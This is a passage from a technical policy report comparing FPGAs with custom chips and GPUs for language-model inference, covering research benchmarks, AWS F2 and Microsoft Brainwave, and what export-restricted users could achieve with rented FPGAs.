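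The power measurements had both chips doing the same work, so multiplying the power gap by the speed gap, which gives 21, does not show how much more energy the FPGA uses. For circuits built only from lookup-table logic, multiplying the area gap by the speed gap (35 × 3.4) gives 119, which is Kuon and Rose's figure for the area gap at equal performance. This figure assumes that the work divides perfectly among copies of the circuit.

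The example leaves out leakage, external memory and connections between chips. The averages in the last row of Kuon and Rose's table come from only a few circuits. A cloud customer pays for silicon and electricity indirectly, through the number of cards needed and the rental price of each.

### Neural networks on both kinds of chip

None of the circuits in the 2006 study was a neural-network accelerator. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, studied three such designs for image recognition. One followed work at Arizona State University, one an Intel design for FPGAs, and one a Waseda University design originally meant for a custom chip. The team adapted each design to three well-known networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which gave nine pairs to compare. All of them ran trained networks, with 8-bit parameters and 16-bit data.

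The FPGA versions took up 8.7 times as much area on average, and the custom versions calculated 2.8 to 6.3 times as fast, averaging 4.3. Multiplying the two averages gives an area gap of about 38 times at equal speed, which is well below 119 but still large.

These numbers are less reliable than the 2007 ones. The FPGA, an Intel Arria 10, used a 20-nanometre process and the custom versions used a 28-nanometre one, which probably makes the speed gap look smaller than it would if both used the same process. The team estimated the FPGA's area by scaling down a published figure for a 65-nanometre chip and warned that the result could be optimistic. The full-size custom designs took too long to lay out, so the team laid out smaller versions and derived correction factors from them. The study has no power figures.

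The speed gap depended heavily on the design. In the Intel-style accelerator, each processing unit passes data to its neighbour, which keeps the wires short. Its VGG-16 version ran at 339 megahertz on the FPGA, and the custom version was 2.8 times as fast. The Waseda-style accelerator needed large selector circuits and far more lookup-table logic. It reached only 186 megahertz on the FPGA, and its custom version was 6.3 times as fast. A design that suits the FPGA can therefore narrow the gap by about a factor of two, similar to what Taka gained from a better matrix-multiplication design on a Versal chip.

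The area gap also varied within each chip. On-chip memory took about three to five times the area of the custom version, while the section that does the multiplying took 13 to 31 times. The Intel-style design had the smallest gap in that section because 72% of the section's logic fitted inside DSP blocks, compared with about a third in the other two designs. It also used a mathematical shortcut that replaces some multiplications with additions. The adders for this had to be built from ordinary programmable logic and took 26 to 28 times the area of the custom version, so the extra area on an FPGA can cancel much of the shortcut's benefit.

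When Boutros and colleagues limited both versions to one memory channel of 17 gigabytes per second, the custom version's average speed advantage fell from 4.3 times to 2.0 times. In one case it was only 15% faster, because both chips spent much of their time waiting for data. The gap should also narrow for a language model serving a single user, where memory speed is usually the limit, provided that the FPGA's memory is as fast as that of the chip it is compared with.

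### Hard blocks and AI engines

The 2018 study recommended more DSP blocks and better support for short numbers, and FPGA makers have moved in that direction. *Beyond Peak Performance* (Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues, 2023) presents the Stratix 10 NX, which has tensor blocks, as Intel's first FPGA optimised for AI. Intel advertises a peak of 143 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the NX. The paper gives a peak of 130 trillion for NVIDIA's T4, a GPU designed mainly for inference. By these figures, tensor blocks let an FPGA match a GPU of roughly the same period, but both numbers are peaks, and five of the paper's eight authors worked for Intel.

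Measured by area, ordinary FPGAs are still clearly mainly programmable logic, although the answer depends on the measure. The Arria 10 in the 2018 comparison has 427,200 logic modules, 2,713 memory blocks and 1,518 DSP blocks. In the study's estimates, a memory block takes up as much area as 40 logic modules, and a DSP block as much as 33. By those figures, programmable logic and its wiring fill about 73% of the combined area of the three block types, and DSP blocks fill less than 9%.

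Most of the arithmetic capacity, however, comes from fixed circuits. In the earlier calculation for AMD's V80, the DSP blocks supplied about two-thirds of the 8-bit capacity, even on the unrealistic assumption that every lookup table became part of a multiplier. AMD's Versal chips depend on fixed circuits even more, since most of their advertised AI speed comes from AI engines, vector processors that run software instructions. Someone using these engines programs them much as they would a GPU, and uses the surrounding FPGA logic mostly to prepare and move data. For AI work, it makes more sense to think of such a chip as a custom accelerator with an FPGA attached.

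This limits how far hard blocks can help a restricted user. An FPGA that used them to match a covered chip's advertised peak would also have a covered chip's TPP. Lookup-table logic adds little to TPP, but it is the least efficient part of the chip for arithmetic.

### A prototype and a projected chip

Some reconfigurable chips avoid much of the FPGA's wiring overhead by being less flexible. A coarse-grained reconfigurable array consists of small arithmetic units, and the user chooses what each unit does and how data flows between them. Because the settings apply to entire numbers instead of single bits, the chip needs far fewer switches. Ando, Eto and colleagues tested one such design, IMAX, in *Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration* (2025). IMAX consists of lanes, each a line of 64 units with small memories between them.

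The team loaded IMAX onto an AMD Versal FPGA and timed it running Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They then used chip-design software to project how a custom version would perform.

| | FPGA prototype | Custom version |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for speed | Measured | Projected |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm | 28 nm |
| Clock speed | 145 MHz | 840 MHz |
| Power | 180 W, nominal rating of the device | 2.16 to 6.1 W per lane, estimated |

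The projected chip's clock is 5.8 times as fast as the prototype's 145 megahertz, even though the chip's transistors are several generations older. Some of this difference probably comes from the prototype itself, since the Intel-style accelerator in the 2018 study ran at more than twice that clock speed on an older FPGA. The power figures can't be meaningfully compared, because one is a rating for a whole device and the other is an estimate for part of a chip.

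Even the difference in clock speed would not carry over fully to a real task. The prototype took 16.3 seconds to run the smallest model with a prompt of 32 tokens and 16 tokens of output. The accelerator spent only 4.5 of those seconds calculating. The small Arm processor that controls it took 5.4 seconds for its share of the work, and copying data to the accelerator took another 5.3. Making only the calculation 5.8 times as fast would reduce the total to about 12.6 seconds.

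Ando and colleagues' main claim is a projection that the custom version would use as little as 1/44 of the energy of NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. The advantage is much smaller with the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, where a short task would take 15.5 joules on the custom chip and 28.4 on the GPU. With the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the GPU uses less energy, 548 joules against 1,149, partly because the accelerator could efficiently handle only 11.5% of the computation and the Arm processor had to do the rest. The GPU is also much faster, taking about 0.8 seconds on a representative task against a projected 5.6 for the custom chip.

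The energy comparison favours the custom chip because the team assumed that the GPU drew its maximum rated power whenever it was active. They acknowledge this, and also that their custom chip exists only as a projection. The projection doesn't apply to someone renting FPGAs, because loading IMAX onto a rented card would give them something like the 145-megahertz prototype, with none of the savings that come from fixed circuits.

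### Newer processes and faster memory

To isolate the effect of programmability, a comparison should use the same manufacturing process for both versions. But a restricted user has to choose among actual products, and the fastest AI chips tend to use newer processes than FPGAs do. The Stratix 10 NX uses a 14-nanometre process, and the Versal in the IMAX study uses a 7-nanometre one. Ando and colleagues list the RTX 4090 at 5 nanometres, and Patel and Singh report that Amazon's Trainium3, a custom 3-nanometre AI chip, began shipping in December 2025. Newer processes fit more circuits into the same area and reduce the energy used per operation, which gives these AI chips an advantage that a same-process comparison deliberately removes.

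A company designing a custom chip would also be unlikely to copy an FPGA design, as these studies had to. In 2018 Boutros and colleagues noted that Google's first TPU had almost 17 times as many multiply-accumulate units as Microsoft's Catapult, an FPGA system for data centres, and ran at 3.5 times the clock speed. The TPU's peak rate was therefore about 60 times as high, although its units handled only low-precision numbers. Kuon and Rose add that circuits designed largely by hand can run three to eight times as fast as the standard-cell circuits in their comparison.

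According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes only a few. Kuon and Rose measured only the core of the chip, so their power gap would overstate the difference between two complete systems that had the same memory and ran a task dominated by data movement. But the H100's memory is four times as fast as the V80's, no matter how good the V80's circuit is.

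The comparison with GPUs is also uncertain because a GPU spends area and energy on handling instructions. An FPGA might therefore come closer to matching a GPU than to matching a custom version of its own design, at least on tasks that suit the FPGA. Multiplying an H100's performance by one of the gaps above would not reliably show how many FPGAs are needed to replace it.

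## Experiments running language models on FPGAs

Most experiments with language models on FPGAs test text generation for one user at a time. The chip then usually spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so an FPGA's limited arithmetic capacity matters less here. In several of these experiments, an FPGA outperformed a data-centre GPU. How much these results matter depends on the size of the model, the software on the GPU and the number of users served.

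### The memory limit and batch size

For a single user, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token, which sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters at one byte each, and all of them must be read from memory to generate each token. AMD's V80 card reads 820 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 820 ÷ 8, or about 102, tokens per second. NVIDIA advertises about 8,000 gigabytes per second for the B200, a current data-centre GPU, so its limit is about 1,000 tokens per second.

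A provider with many users can process their texts together as a batch. The chip then reads each parameter once and uses it for one token in every text, so total output grows with the batch size until the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion for this model.

| Chip | Memory speed (GB per second) | Peak 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | Limit for one user (tokens per second) | Batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit | Limit with large batches (tokens per second) |
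|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD V80 | 820 | 25 | 102 | 15 | 1,560 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2,000 | 624 | 250 | 156 | 39,000 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

*LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the A100, NVIDIA's 2020 GPU, and the V80's arithmetic rate for a design running at 250 megahertz. On these figures, the A100's limit is 2.4 times the V80's for one user and 25 times the V80's with large batches. A V80 design running at one gigahertz, four times as fast, would have a large-batch limit of about 6,200 tokens per second.

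The table leaves out the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation and is read again for each new token. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters needs 537 megabytes of cache for 4,096 tokens. Users share the parameters but not the caches, so when conversations are long, memory bandwidth limits the speed of even a large batch. If every user has a conversation of that length, the V80's 32 gigabytes hold the model and 44 caches, and the A100's 80 gigabytes hold the model and 134. The V80 is then limited to about 1,100 tokens per second and the A100 to about 3,400, only three times as many. Batching therefore helps a GPU most when conversations are short.

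When a model reads a prompt, unlike when it writes an answer, the chip has all the tokens from the start and can process them together, so it uses each parameter many times even for a single user. The speed is therefore limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic, which gives GPUs a large advantage over FPGAs.

### Early wins for FPGAs

Boutros and colleagues measured the effect of batch size in *Beyond Peak Performance*, first presented at a conference in 2020. They compared Intel's Stratix 10 NX FPGA with two NVIDIA GPUs, the T4 and the V100. In batches of six, the FPGA calculated on average 24 times as fast as the T4 and 12 times as fast as the V100. In batches of 32, it calculated five times as fast as the T4 and twice as fast as the V100.

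The tests ran simple layered networks and recurrent networks, an older type used for speech and text. One example has eight matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, or about 8.4 million parameters. The FPGA kept all the parameters in on-chip memory, which avoided the main memory bottleneck. A language model with billions of parameters does not fit in on-chip memory, so these large leads are weak evidence of how well an FPGA would run one.

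*Exploration of Low Numeric Precision Deep Learning Inference Using Intel FPGAs* (2018) had already reported that batch size barely affected an image recognition design on Intel's Stratix 10 FPGA, while GPUs typically did best with large batches.

In *FlightLLM*, Dai, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran real language models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion, serving one user at a time. They removed some parameters and compressed the rest to about 3.5 bits each. During generation, their design kept intermediate results on the chip, which raised the share of memory bandwidth it used from 35.6% to 65.9%. With this design, AMD's U280 card answered faster than NVIDIA's V100S, and its energy efficiency was 6.0 times that of the V100S and 4.2 times that of the A100. On the VHK158, a newer AMD FPGA, the design produced 1.2 times as many tokens per second as the A100.

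The GPUs in this comparison ran SmoothQuant, a compression method that stores parameters at 8 bits, so they read more than twice as many bytes per parameter as the FPGA. GPU software has also improved since. He et al. report that faster attention routines and stronger compression made an A100 2.38 times as fast on Llama 2 7B and 3.27 times as energy-efficient. With those improvements, the GPU ran 2 to 6.37 times as fast as leading FPGA designs, including FlightLLM, and was about as energy-efficient or better.

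He et al. conclude from this that FPGAs limited to arithmetic often underperform GPUs because they have fewer computing resources. They designed LUT-LLM to avoid much of the arithmetic.

### LUT-LLM

LUT-LLM uses the lookup method described earlier for most of a model's multiplications. FPGAs suit this approach because they have many small memories spread among their computing units. According to He and colleagues, the V80 has 14.9 times as many on-chip memory units as the A100, with 2.5 times the total capacity.

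In its simplest form, the method uses too much memory. LUT-LLM groups the input numbers in pairs and stores 64 patterns for each pair. A list of 4,096 numbers has 2,048 pairs. With a 4,096 × 4,096 table of parameters, storing a one-byte answer for every pair, pattern and column would take 2,048 × 64 × 4,096 bytes, or 537 megabytes. The original table takes 34 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Loading the answers would take far longer than the time saved on arithmetic.

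He and colleagues therefore replace the parameters with patterns as well. Each group of 512 parameter pairs shares 16 patterns, so the group needs only 64 × 16 stored answers. The method has two stages:

1. Before the model runs, software chooses the patterns, calculates the answer for each combination of an input pattern and a parameter pattern, and gives every parameter pair a 4-bit number that identifies its pattern.
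2. While the model runs, the chip finds the closest pattern for each input pair and fetches the row of 16 answers that belongs to it. Each column uses its 4-bit number to pick an answer from the row and adds it to a running total.

The stored answers now take about 17 megabytes and the 4-bit numbers about 4. The total of 21 megabytes is smaller than the 16-bit table but 2.5 times the size of a 4-bit version. LUT-LLM still uses 32-bit arithmetic for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. According to He et al., the design reduces the total number of arithmetic operations by a factor of four.

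For LUT-LLM, He and colleagues converted Qwen 3, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and ran it on a V80. They compared its performance with that of two GPUs, the A100 and AMD's Instinct MI210. LUT-LLM was 3.29 times as fast as the MI210 running the model at 8 bits. It was 1.46 times as fast as the A100 running at 16 bits, 1.21 times at 8 bits and 1.10 times at 4 bits. Its energy efficiency was 6.60 times that of the MI210 and 3.05 to 5.94 times that of the A100, depending on the precision. The largest speed advantage was over the MI210, which had weaker software, since the fast low-precision routines used on the A100 do not support it.

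He and colleagues intend their design for single-user inference and do not report the batch size they tested, so their results are not evidence of how well it would serve many users.

The converted model performed slightly worse than the 16-bit original, losing between 0.7 and 4.4 percentage points on eight language tests. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, its score fell from 33.1% to 30.8%. Converting the model took about 10 hours on an A100, whereas an earlier lookup method needed more than 1,000 hours. The method still requires a GPU, but the amount of GPU time it needs is easy to obtain.

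The memory limit helps explain the speed results. He and colleagues calculate that their design loads its tables at 250 gigabytes per second, less than a third of the V80's rated bandwidth. If it reads 21 megabytes for every 16.8 million parameters, it reads about 2.1 gigabytes per token for the whole model, which limits it to roughly 120 tokens per second. A 4-bit version of the model takes 0.85 gigabytes, so the A100's limit is about 2,350 tokens per second. LUT-LLM could have been faster than the A100 only if the GPU was running at less than a tenth of the speed its memory allows.

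Small models often leave a large GPU underused because fixed delays take up much of the time for each token. He and colleagues acknowledge the problem. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the A100 used only 60% as much of its bandwidth at 4 bits as at 8 bits. When they extrapolated their results to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, LUT-LLM was still 1.2 times as fast as the A100 at 8 bits, but only 0.8 times as fast at 4 bits. The A100 would therefore be faster with a larger model and its best software.

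*SpeedLLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides much weaker evidence. It reports a design that runs a model on a U280 up to 4.8 times as fast as an unoptimised version of the same design, with 1.18 times the energy efficiency. The model has only 15 million parameters and was trained on simple stories. At one byte per parameter, it would fit in the on-chip memory of a large FPGA. The paper compares the U280 with GPUs only on price, listing it at about $8,000, the V100S at $12,000 and the A100 at $17,000.

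### Results from 2026

The largest speed advantage over a data-centre GPU in the 2026 studies is a projection. In *FlexLLM*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built separate circuits for reading prompts and writing answers, and switched between them by reconfiguring the chip in about 0.3 seconds. They ran the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on a U280 and measured 1.64 times the A100's generation speed and 3.14 times its energy efficiency. For the V80, they scaled up the U280 results and projected 6.55 times the A100's speed and 4.13 times its energy efficiency.

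These figures compare a model with mostly 4-bit parameters on the FPGA with a 16-bit model on the GPU. When Zhang and colleagues used a 4-bit model on the A100 too, the V80's projected performance was better only with long outputs. Compression also raised the FPGA model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.94 to 12.68 on a standard test. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a short answer, the GPU had a clear advantage.

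*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports that an FPGA generated 643 tokens per second, compared with 407 for NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, and used about a ninth of the energy per token. The model has an unusual architecture in which much of the network is inactive at any moment. The FPGA used whole numbers, while the GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which need far more memory traffic. The GPU's memory delivers about 1,800 gigabytes per second, so at 407 tokens per second the GPU could read at most 4.4 gigabytes per token, or about 1.1 billion 32-bit parameters. This was therefore another test with a small model, or at least one that uses few of its parameters for each token.

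*SwiftKV* (2026) reports running a somewhat larger model, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, at 81.5 tokens per second on AMD's U55C card. That is about 60% of the maximum speed the card's memory allows. In the same comparison, FlightLLM reached 55 tokens per second and another FPGA design, EdgeLLM, reached 69.4. SwiftKV also produced nearly twice as many tokens per joule as either of them. But the comparison covers only FPGAs, so it does not show that they have caught up with GPUs.

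In *Cruella*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison with a GPU. They measured six models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on a U55C and on NVIDIA's A40, a data-centre GPU from 2020. Each chip served one user, both read the same number of bytes per token, and the GPU ran well-optimised software. With 512 tokens of context, the GPU was 2.7 times as fast on average but used 1.75 times as much energy per token. With 16,000 tokens, it was 4.2 times as fast and used 1.18 times as much energy.

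The A40's memory is only about 1.5 times as fast as the U55C's, so memory speed does not explain the whole gap. Running Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters required reading 6.73 gigabytes per token, because Yang and colleagues kept part of the model at 16 bits. At 460 gigabytes per second, the U55C could therefore generate at most 68 tokens per second. It generated 36.8, or 54% of that limit. The A40 was about 2.1 times as fast, reaching roughly 75% of its limit of 103. The FPGA spent much of its time on steps that read no parameters, such as choosing the next token from a list of candidates. These steps depend on ordinary arithmetic, for which the FPGA had little spare capacity.

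The gap grew to 3.0 times with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, even though the model reads fewer bytes per token. Selecting each token from about 201,000 options took a third of the FPGA's time in simulations. Yang and colleagues believe wider circuits for such steps could narrow the gap. They had already halved the width of one of these circuits because the full version would not fit alongside their new multipliers.

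Some researchers use FPGAs to assist GPUs rather than replace them. In *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026), an FPGA searches stored text or earlier parts of a conversation for relevant material, and a GPU does most of the arithmetic. A GPU system without the FPGA used 1.07 to 4.66 times as much energy as the combination. For some tasks, the combination's speed advantage grew with the batch size, because batching made the GPU's arithmetic more efficient but did not help with the searching. This is an exception to the rule that FPGAs do best with small batches, but a user without GPUs cannot benefit from it.

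### How fair the comparisons are

The table gives the FPGA's speed and energy efficiency as multiples of the comparison chip's. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | Model | FPGA | Compared with | Batch size | Speed | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boutros and colleagues | Small recurrent and layered networks | Stratix 10 NX | T4; V100 | 6 | 24×; 12× | – |
| Same | Same | Same | T4; V100 | 32 | 5×; 2× | – |
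| Dai and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | U280 | V100S; A100 | 1 | Faster than V100S | 6.0×; 4.2× |
| Same | Same | VHK158 | A100 | 1 | 1.2× | – |
| He and colleagues | 1.7 billion | V80 | MI210 | Not given | 3.29× | 6.60× |
| Same | Same | V80 | A100 | Not given | 1.10–1.46× | 3.05–5.94× |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 million | U280 | Own unoptimised design | Not given | Up to 4.8× | 1.18× |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 billion | U280 | A100 at 16 bits | Not given | 1.64× | 3.14× |
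| Same | Same | V80, projected | A100 at 16 bits | Not given | 6.55× | 4.13× |
| *SymbolicLight V2* | Small or sparse | FPGA | RTX 5090 at 32 bits | 1 | 1.58× | 9.1× |
| *SwiftKV* | 7 billion | U55C | EdgeLLM on an FPGA | 1 | 1.17× | 1.98× |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 to 20 billion | U55C | A40, same bytes per token | 1 | 0.37× | 1.75× |

FPGAs tend to show larger speed advantages over GPUs when the comparison is less equal. In the study by Yang and colleagues, where both chips read the same bytes and the GPU had good software, the FPGA was slower on average. None of the data-centre GPUs in the table is newer than the MI210, from 2021, and none of the studies tested an FPGA against an H100 or a Blackwell data-centre GPU. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, has memory four times as fast as the A100's.

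Several authors also have ties to FPGA makers. Besides the Intel employees behind the 2020 study, two *FlexLLM* authors work for AMD. Jason Cong, who co-wrote both *FlexLLM* and *LUT-LLM*, discloses a financial interest in AMD. These ties are a reason to look closely at how the researchers chose the GPU baselines, though they don't invalidate the measurements.

FPGA researchers have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. On the age of the GPUs, He and colleagues chose chips from a similar manufacturing generation so that the comparison would test the design rather than the manufacturing process. Zhang and colleagues gave the GPU an advantage by comparing a 16-nanometre U280 with a 7-nanometre A100. Taking the manufacturing process into account is fair if the aim is to decide which kind of chip to design next, but someone renting chips has to compare the FPGAs and GPUs on offer, whatever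 process they use.

Dai and colleagues justify single-user tests by arguing that chatbots and code completion need quick answers and that providers usually set the batch size to one, while He and colleagues have robots and home devices in mind. A robot serves one user, but the argument is less convincing for a cloud service, where the operator can add new requests to a running batch and still answer each user quickly. Yang and colleagues limit their claims to single-user generation. They say that with batching, much of their design would lack enough arithmetic capacity and would need faster multipliers.

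Another argument is that FPGAs can adopt new number formats after manufacture. Yang and colleagues tested this with MXFP4, a 4-bit format from 2023 in which groups of 32 numbers share a scale. With a circuit that handles the format directly, the same card generated text up to 1.87 times as fast as it did with 16-bit parameters. But the A40, which also predates MXFP4, ran the same models faster than the FPGA, even though it had to convert the numbers in software as it ran. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support the format in hardware.

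The energy advantage is better supported. It appears in every comparison with GPUs that measured energy, although in the fairest one it is only 1.75 times with short contexts and nearly disappears with long ones. Yang and colleagues measured the energy used by the cards but not by the rest of the server. Cloud customers pay by the hour and only indirectly for electricity, so better energy efficiency would help a restricted user only if the provider passed on the saving.

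Zhang and colleagues also address the complaint that FPGAs take too long to program. They built their system in under two months with about 1,000 lines of new code, using a library of ready-made circuits. Designs written from scratch can exceed 100,000 lines. If others can repeat this, the shortage of specialists will matter less. China already has such specialists. Dai and colleagues work at Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Infinigence-AI, and Wang and colleagues work at research institutions in Beijing.

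### Larger models and bulk reading

The experiments show that one FPGA card can run a model of up to 20 billion parameters for a single user at speeds practical for conversation. At 36.8 tokens per second, the U55C could generate about 3.2 million tokens a day with Llama 3.1 8B. For a user who needs no more than this, one card already meets the performance condition.

The largest open models are far beyond this range. Yang and colleagues mention Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them in MXFP4. At 4.25 bits per parameter, including the shared scales, it takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Holding it would require 47 V80s or 93 U55Cs, compared with 19 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. The model reads only some of its parameters for each token, which eases the memory limit, but the cards would have to exchange data during every token. Yang and colleagues note that researchers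 have built machines for language models from several FPGA boards. The experiments above are all far smaller, so they don't show whether dozens of rented FPGAs could run such a model at a useful speed.

Surveillance and intelligence analysis, two of the uses that worried BIS in 2022, would probably involve reading large amounts of text and writing short summaries or labels. Most of the work would then be prompt processing, the task at which FPGAs are weakest. The Cruella design reads prompts one token at a time. At its measured memory speed of about 350 gigabytes per second, it would take about 16 to 19 seconds to read a 1,000-token document with Llama 3.1 8B. An A100 at its full 16-bit rate would need about 0.05 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' U280 design processes several prompt tokens together, but it took 1.65 seconds per 1,000 tokens with a model about an eighth of the size. They calculate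 that a 64,000-token prompt could take the U280 more than an hour unless the system first compressed the text. These speeds could be enough for an analyst with a few hundred documents a day, but an agency that wanted to read millions of messages a day would need a very large number of cards.

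## FPGAs and other alternative chips in commercial clouds

Cloud companies provide access to FPGAs in different ways. Microsoft built its own circuits and offered customers services that ran on them. Amazon rents out FPGAs that customers program themselves. Oracle has installed servers from Positron, an American start-up that sells FPGAs with circuits for language models already designed. A user restricted by export controls would need both the chips and a circuit that runs AI models well, and few cloud offerings include both.

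### Microsoft's Catapult and Brainwave

Microsoft's Catapult programme produced the largest known deployment of FPGAs in a cloud, and its Brainwave system ran neural networks on those chips. An accelerator normally gets its work through the processor of the server it sits in. Microsoft instead connected the FPGAs directly to the data-centre network, so a server could send a request to a pool of FPGAs elsewhere without going through software on another machine. Microsoft engineer Doug Burger said this reduced delays, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Enlists FPGAs for Real-Time AI* (2017).

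Brainwave used a "soft" processor, built from an FPGA's configurable parts. It could run different neural networks as programs, without a new circuit for each. According to TOP500's *Microsoft takes FPGA powered deep learning to the next level*, Microsoft considered this more flexible than a custom chip such as Google's TPU, and especially suitable for running trained networks that must return results quickly.

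In a 2017 demonstration on Intel's Stratix 10 FPGA, Microsoft reported 39.5 trillion operations per second on a large recurrent network. The chip answered each request in under a millisecond, without batching. It performed more than 130,000 operations per clock cycle, which implies a clock speed of about 300 megahertz. The calculations used an 8-bit floating-point format that Microsoft had designed. NVIDIA's V100, the leading GPU of the time, had a peak of 120 trillion operations per second on higher-precision numbers, according to TOP500. That peak is about three times Microsoft's figure, but Microsoft measured sustained speed on single requests, where GPUs usually fall far short of their peaks.

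The demonstration provides little evidence about current language models. Microsoft described the network as five times larger than ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. Even if "larger" refers to parameters, the network had well under a billion.

Microsoft opened Brainwave to outside customers in a 2018 preview. Microsoft's *Real-time AI* gives the example of a factory where cameras check parts for defects and human inspectors have only seconds to decide whether a flagged part is faulty. Based on its own measurements, the company claimed competitive cost and the lowest delay in the industry. Brainwave shows that the owner of a data centre can link FPGAs into a useful pool, but a tenant who rents FPGAs has to accept whatever links the provider has installed.

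### Amazon's F1 and F2 instances

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents FPGAs by the hour as part of "instances", which are servers, or parts of servers, in fixed configurations. AWS's *Amazon EC2 F1 Instances, Customizable FPGAs for Hardware Acceleration* (2017) introduced the first generation, with up to eight 16-nanometre Xilinx FPGAs per instance, each with 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory. In the largest size, the FPGAs could exchange 12 gigabytes per second in each direction over the server's internal connections. They also shared a ring that carried 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second.

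The second generation, F2, became generally available in December 2024. It uses AMD's VU47P, an FPGA with 16 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and again offers up to eight per instance. AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* lists 80 gigabytes of memory per FPGA, so about 64 gigabytes must be slower memory. The prices in the table come from RunsOn, a third-party service that tracks AWS prices, which vary by region.

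| Instance | FPGAs | FPGA memory (GB) | Network (gigabits per second) | Price per hour | Price per FPGA-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f2.6xlarge | 1 | 80 | 12.5 | – | – |
| f2.12xlarge | 2 | 160 | 25 | $3.96 (Virginia) | $1.98 |
| f2.48xlarge | 8 | 640 | 100 | $19.80 (Frankfurt) | $2.48 |

AWS put the smallest F2 size on sale in Virginia, Oregon and London (*Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge*, 2025). In November 2025, it added Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada to the F2 regions (*Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available*, 2025). CloudPrice's *f2.12xlarge* lists the two-FPGA size in eight regions. None of the locations in AWS's announcements is in China, so a user there would have to reach the FPGAs over the internet.

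The VU47P almost certainly falls below the export-control threshold. It would need to perform 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second to reach a TPP of 1,600, and even AMD's newer V80 performs only about 65 trillion with its DSP blocks at one gigahertz.

AWS markets F2 instances for genomics, video processing, big data and network acceleration, not for large AI models. In its developer guide, it advertises graph-database analysis 95 times as fast as on ordinary processors. Demand for these uses probably determines how many F2 servers Amazon buys, so sudden demand from an AI developer would be hard to meet.

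A Chinese company could avoid American clouds by renting from a Chinese one, but the Chinese cloud would first have to obtain the chips. Large American FPGAs need an export licence under entry 3A001.a.7, though those that Chinese clouds bought for civil use before 2020 may have been exported without a licence.

### Practical limits for a tenant

An F2 FPGA can hold a small language model. After compression, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in the Cruella experiment took up less than half of the FPGA's 16 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would fill that memory and leave no room for the key-value cache. The FPGA's other memory has more space but is much slower.

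Larger models need several FPGAs, and the links between them are slow. Every F2 size provides 12.5 gigabits per second of network capacity per FPGA. AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* lists an instance with four NVIDIA GB200 GPUs and a 1,600-gigabit-per-second network, which gives each GPU 400 gigabits per second, 32 times as much. Those GPUs can also exchange data directly at 1,800 gigabytes per second, while F1's internal connections carry 12 gigabytes per second and its ring carries 50. Amazon rents the GB200 only in systems of 36 to 72 GPUs, while an F2 instance has at most eight FPGAs. A tenant who needs more FPGAs has to rent several instances and connect them over the ordinary network.

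The giant open model Kimi K3 would need 12 of the largest F2 instances to fit in high-bandwidth memory. At the Frankfurt price, these would cost about $238 an hour. The tenant could divide the model in two ways:

- **By layers.** Each FPGA holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. The messages are small, so the network can carry them easily. But a single user's token passes through the FPGAs one after another, and most of them are idle at any moment.
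- **Within layers.** Every FPGA holds a slice of each layer, so all of them can read their memories at once. They then have to combine their results in every layer before any of them can continue, and the delay of each exchange adds up.

The first method suits F2's network better but needs many simultaneous users to keep the FPGAs busy. A spy agency reading millions of messages could generate enough requests, but the FPGAs' other weakness, slow prompt processing, would then slow it down.

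The tenant also needs a circuit, which requires scarce engineers and another long software run after every design change. Developers can sell finished circuits, called Amazon FPGA Images, to other AWS customers on Amazon's online marketplace. A good language-model circuit sold there would spare tenants from designing their own, but it would not improve the memory or the network.

### What the speed costs

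GPU prices differ between providers and change often, so it is more useful to work out the price at which a GPU becomes the better deal. An F2 FPGA costs $1.98 an hour in Virginia. Suppose that it reads 460 gigabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory, like AMD's U55C card, which also has 16 gigabytes. Suppose too that it matches the newer V80's 65 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is generous to F2. A GPU then gives more speed per dollar if it rents for less than these amounts:

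| GPU | Break-even price per hour, by memory speed | Break-even price per hour, by peak 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | $8.60 | $19 |
| NVIDIA H100 | $14.40 | $60 |
| NVIDIA B200 | $34.40 | $137 |

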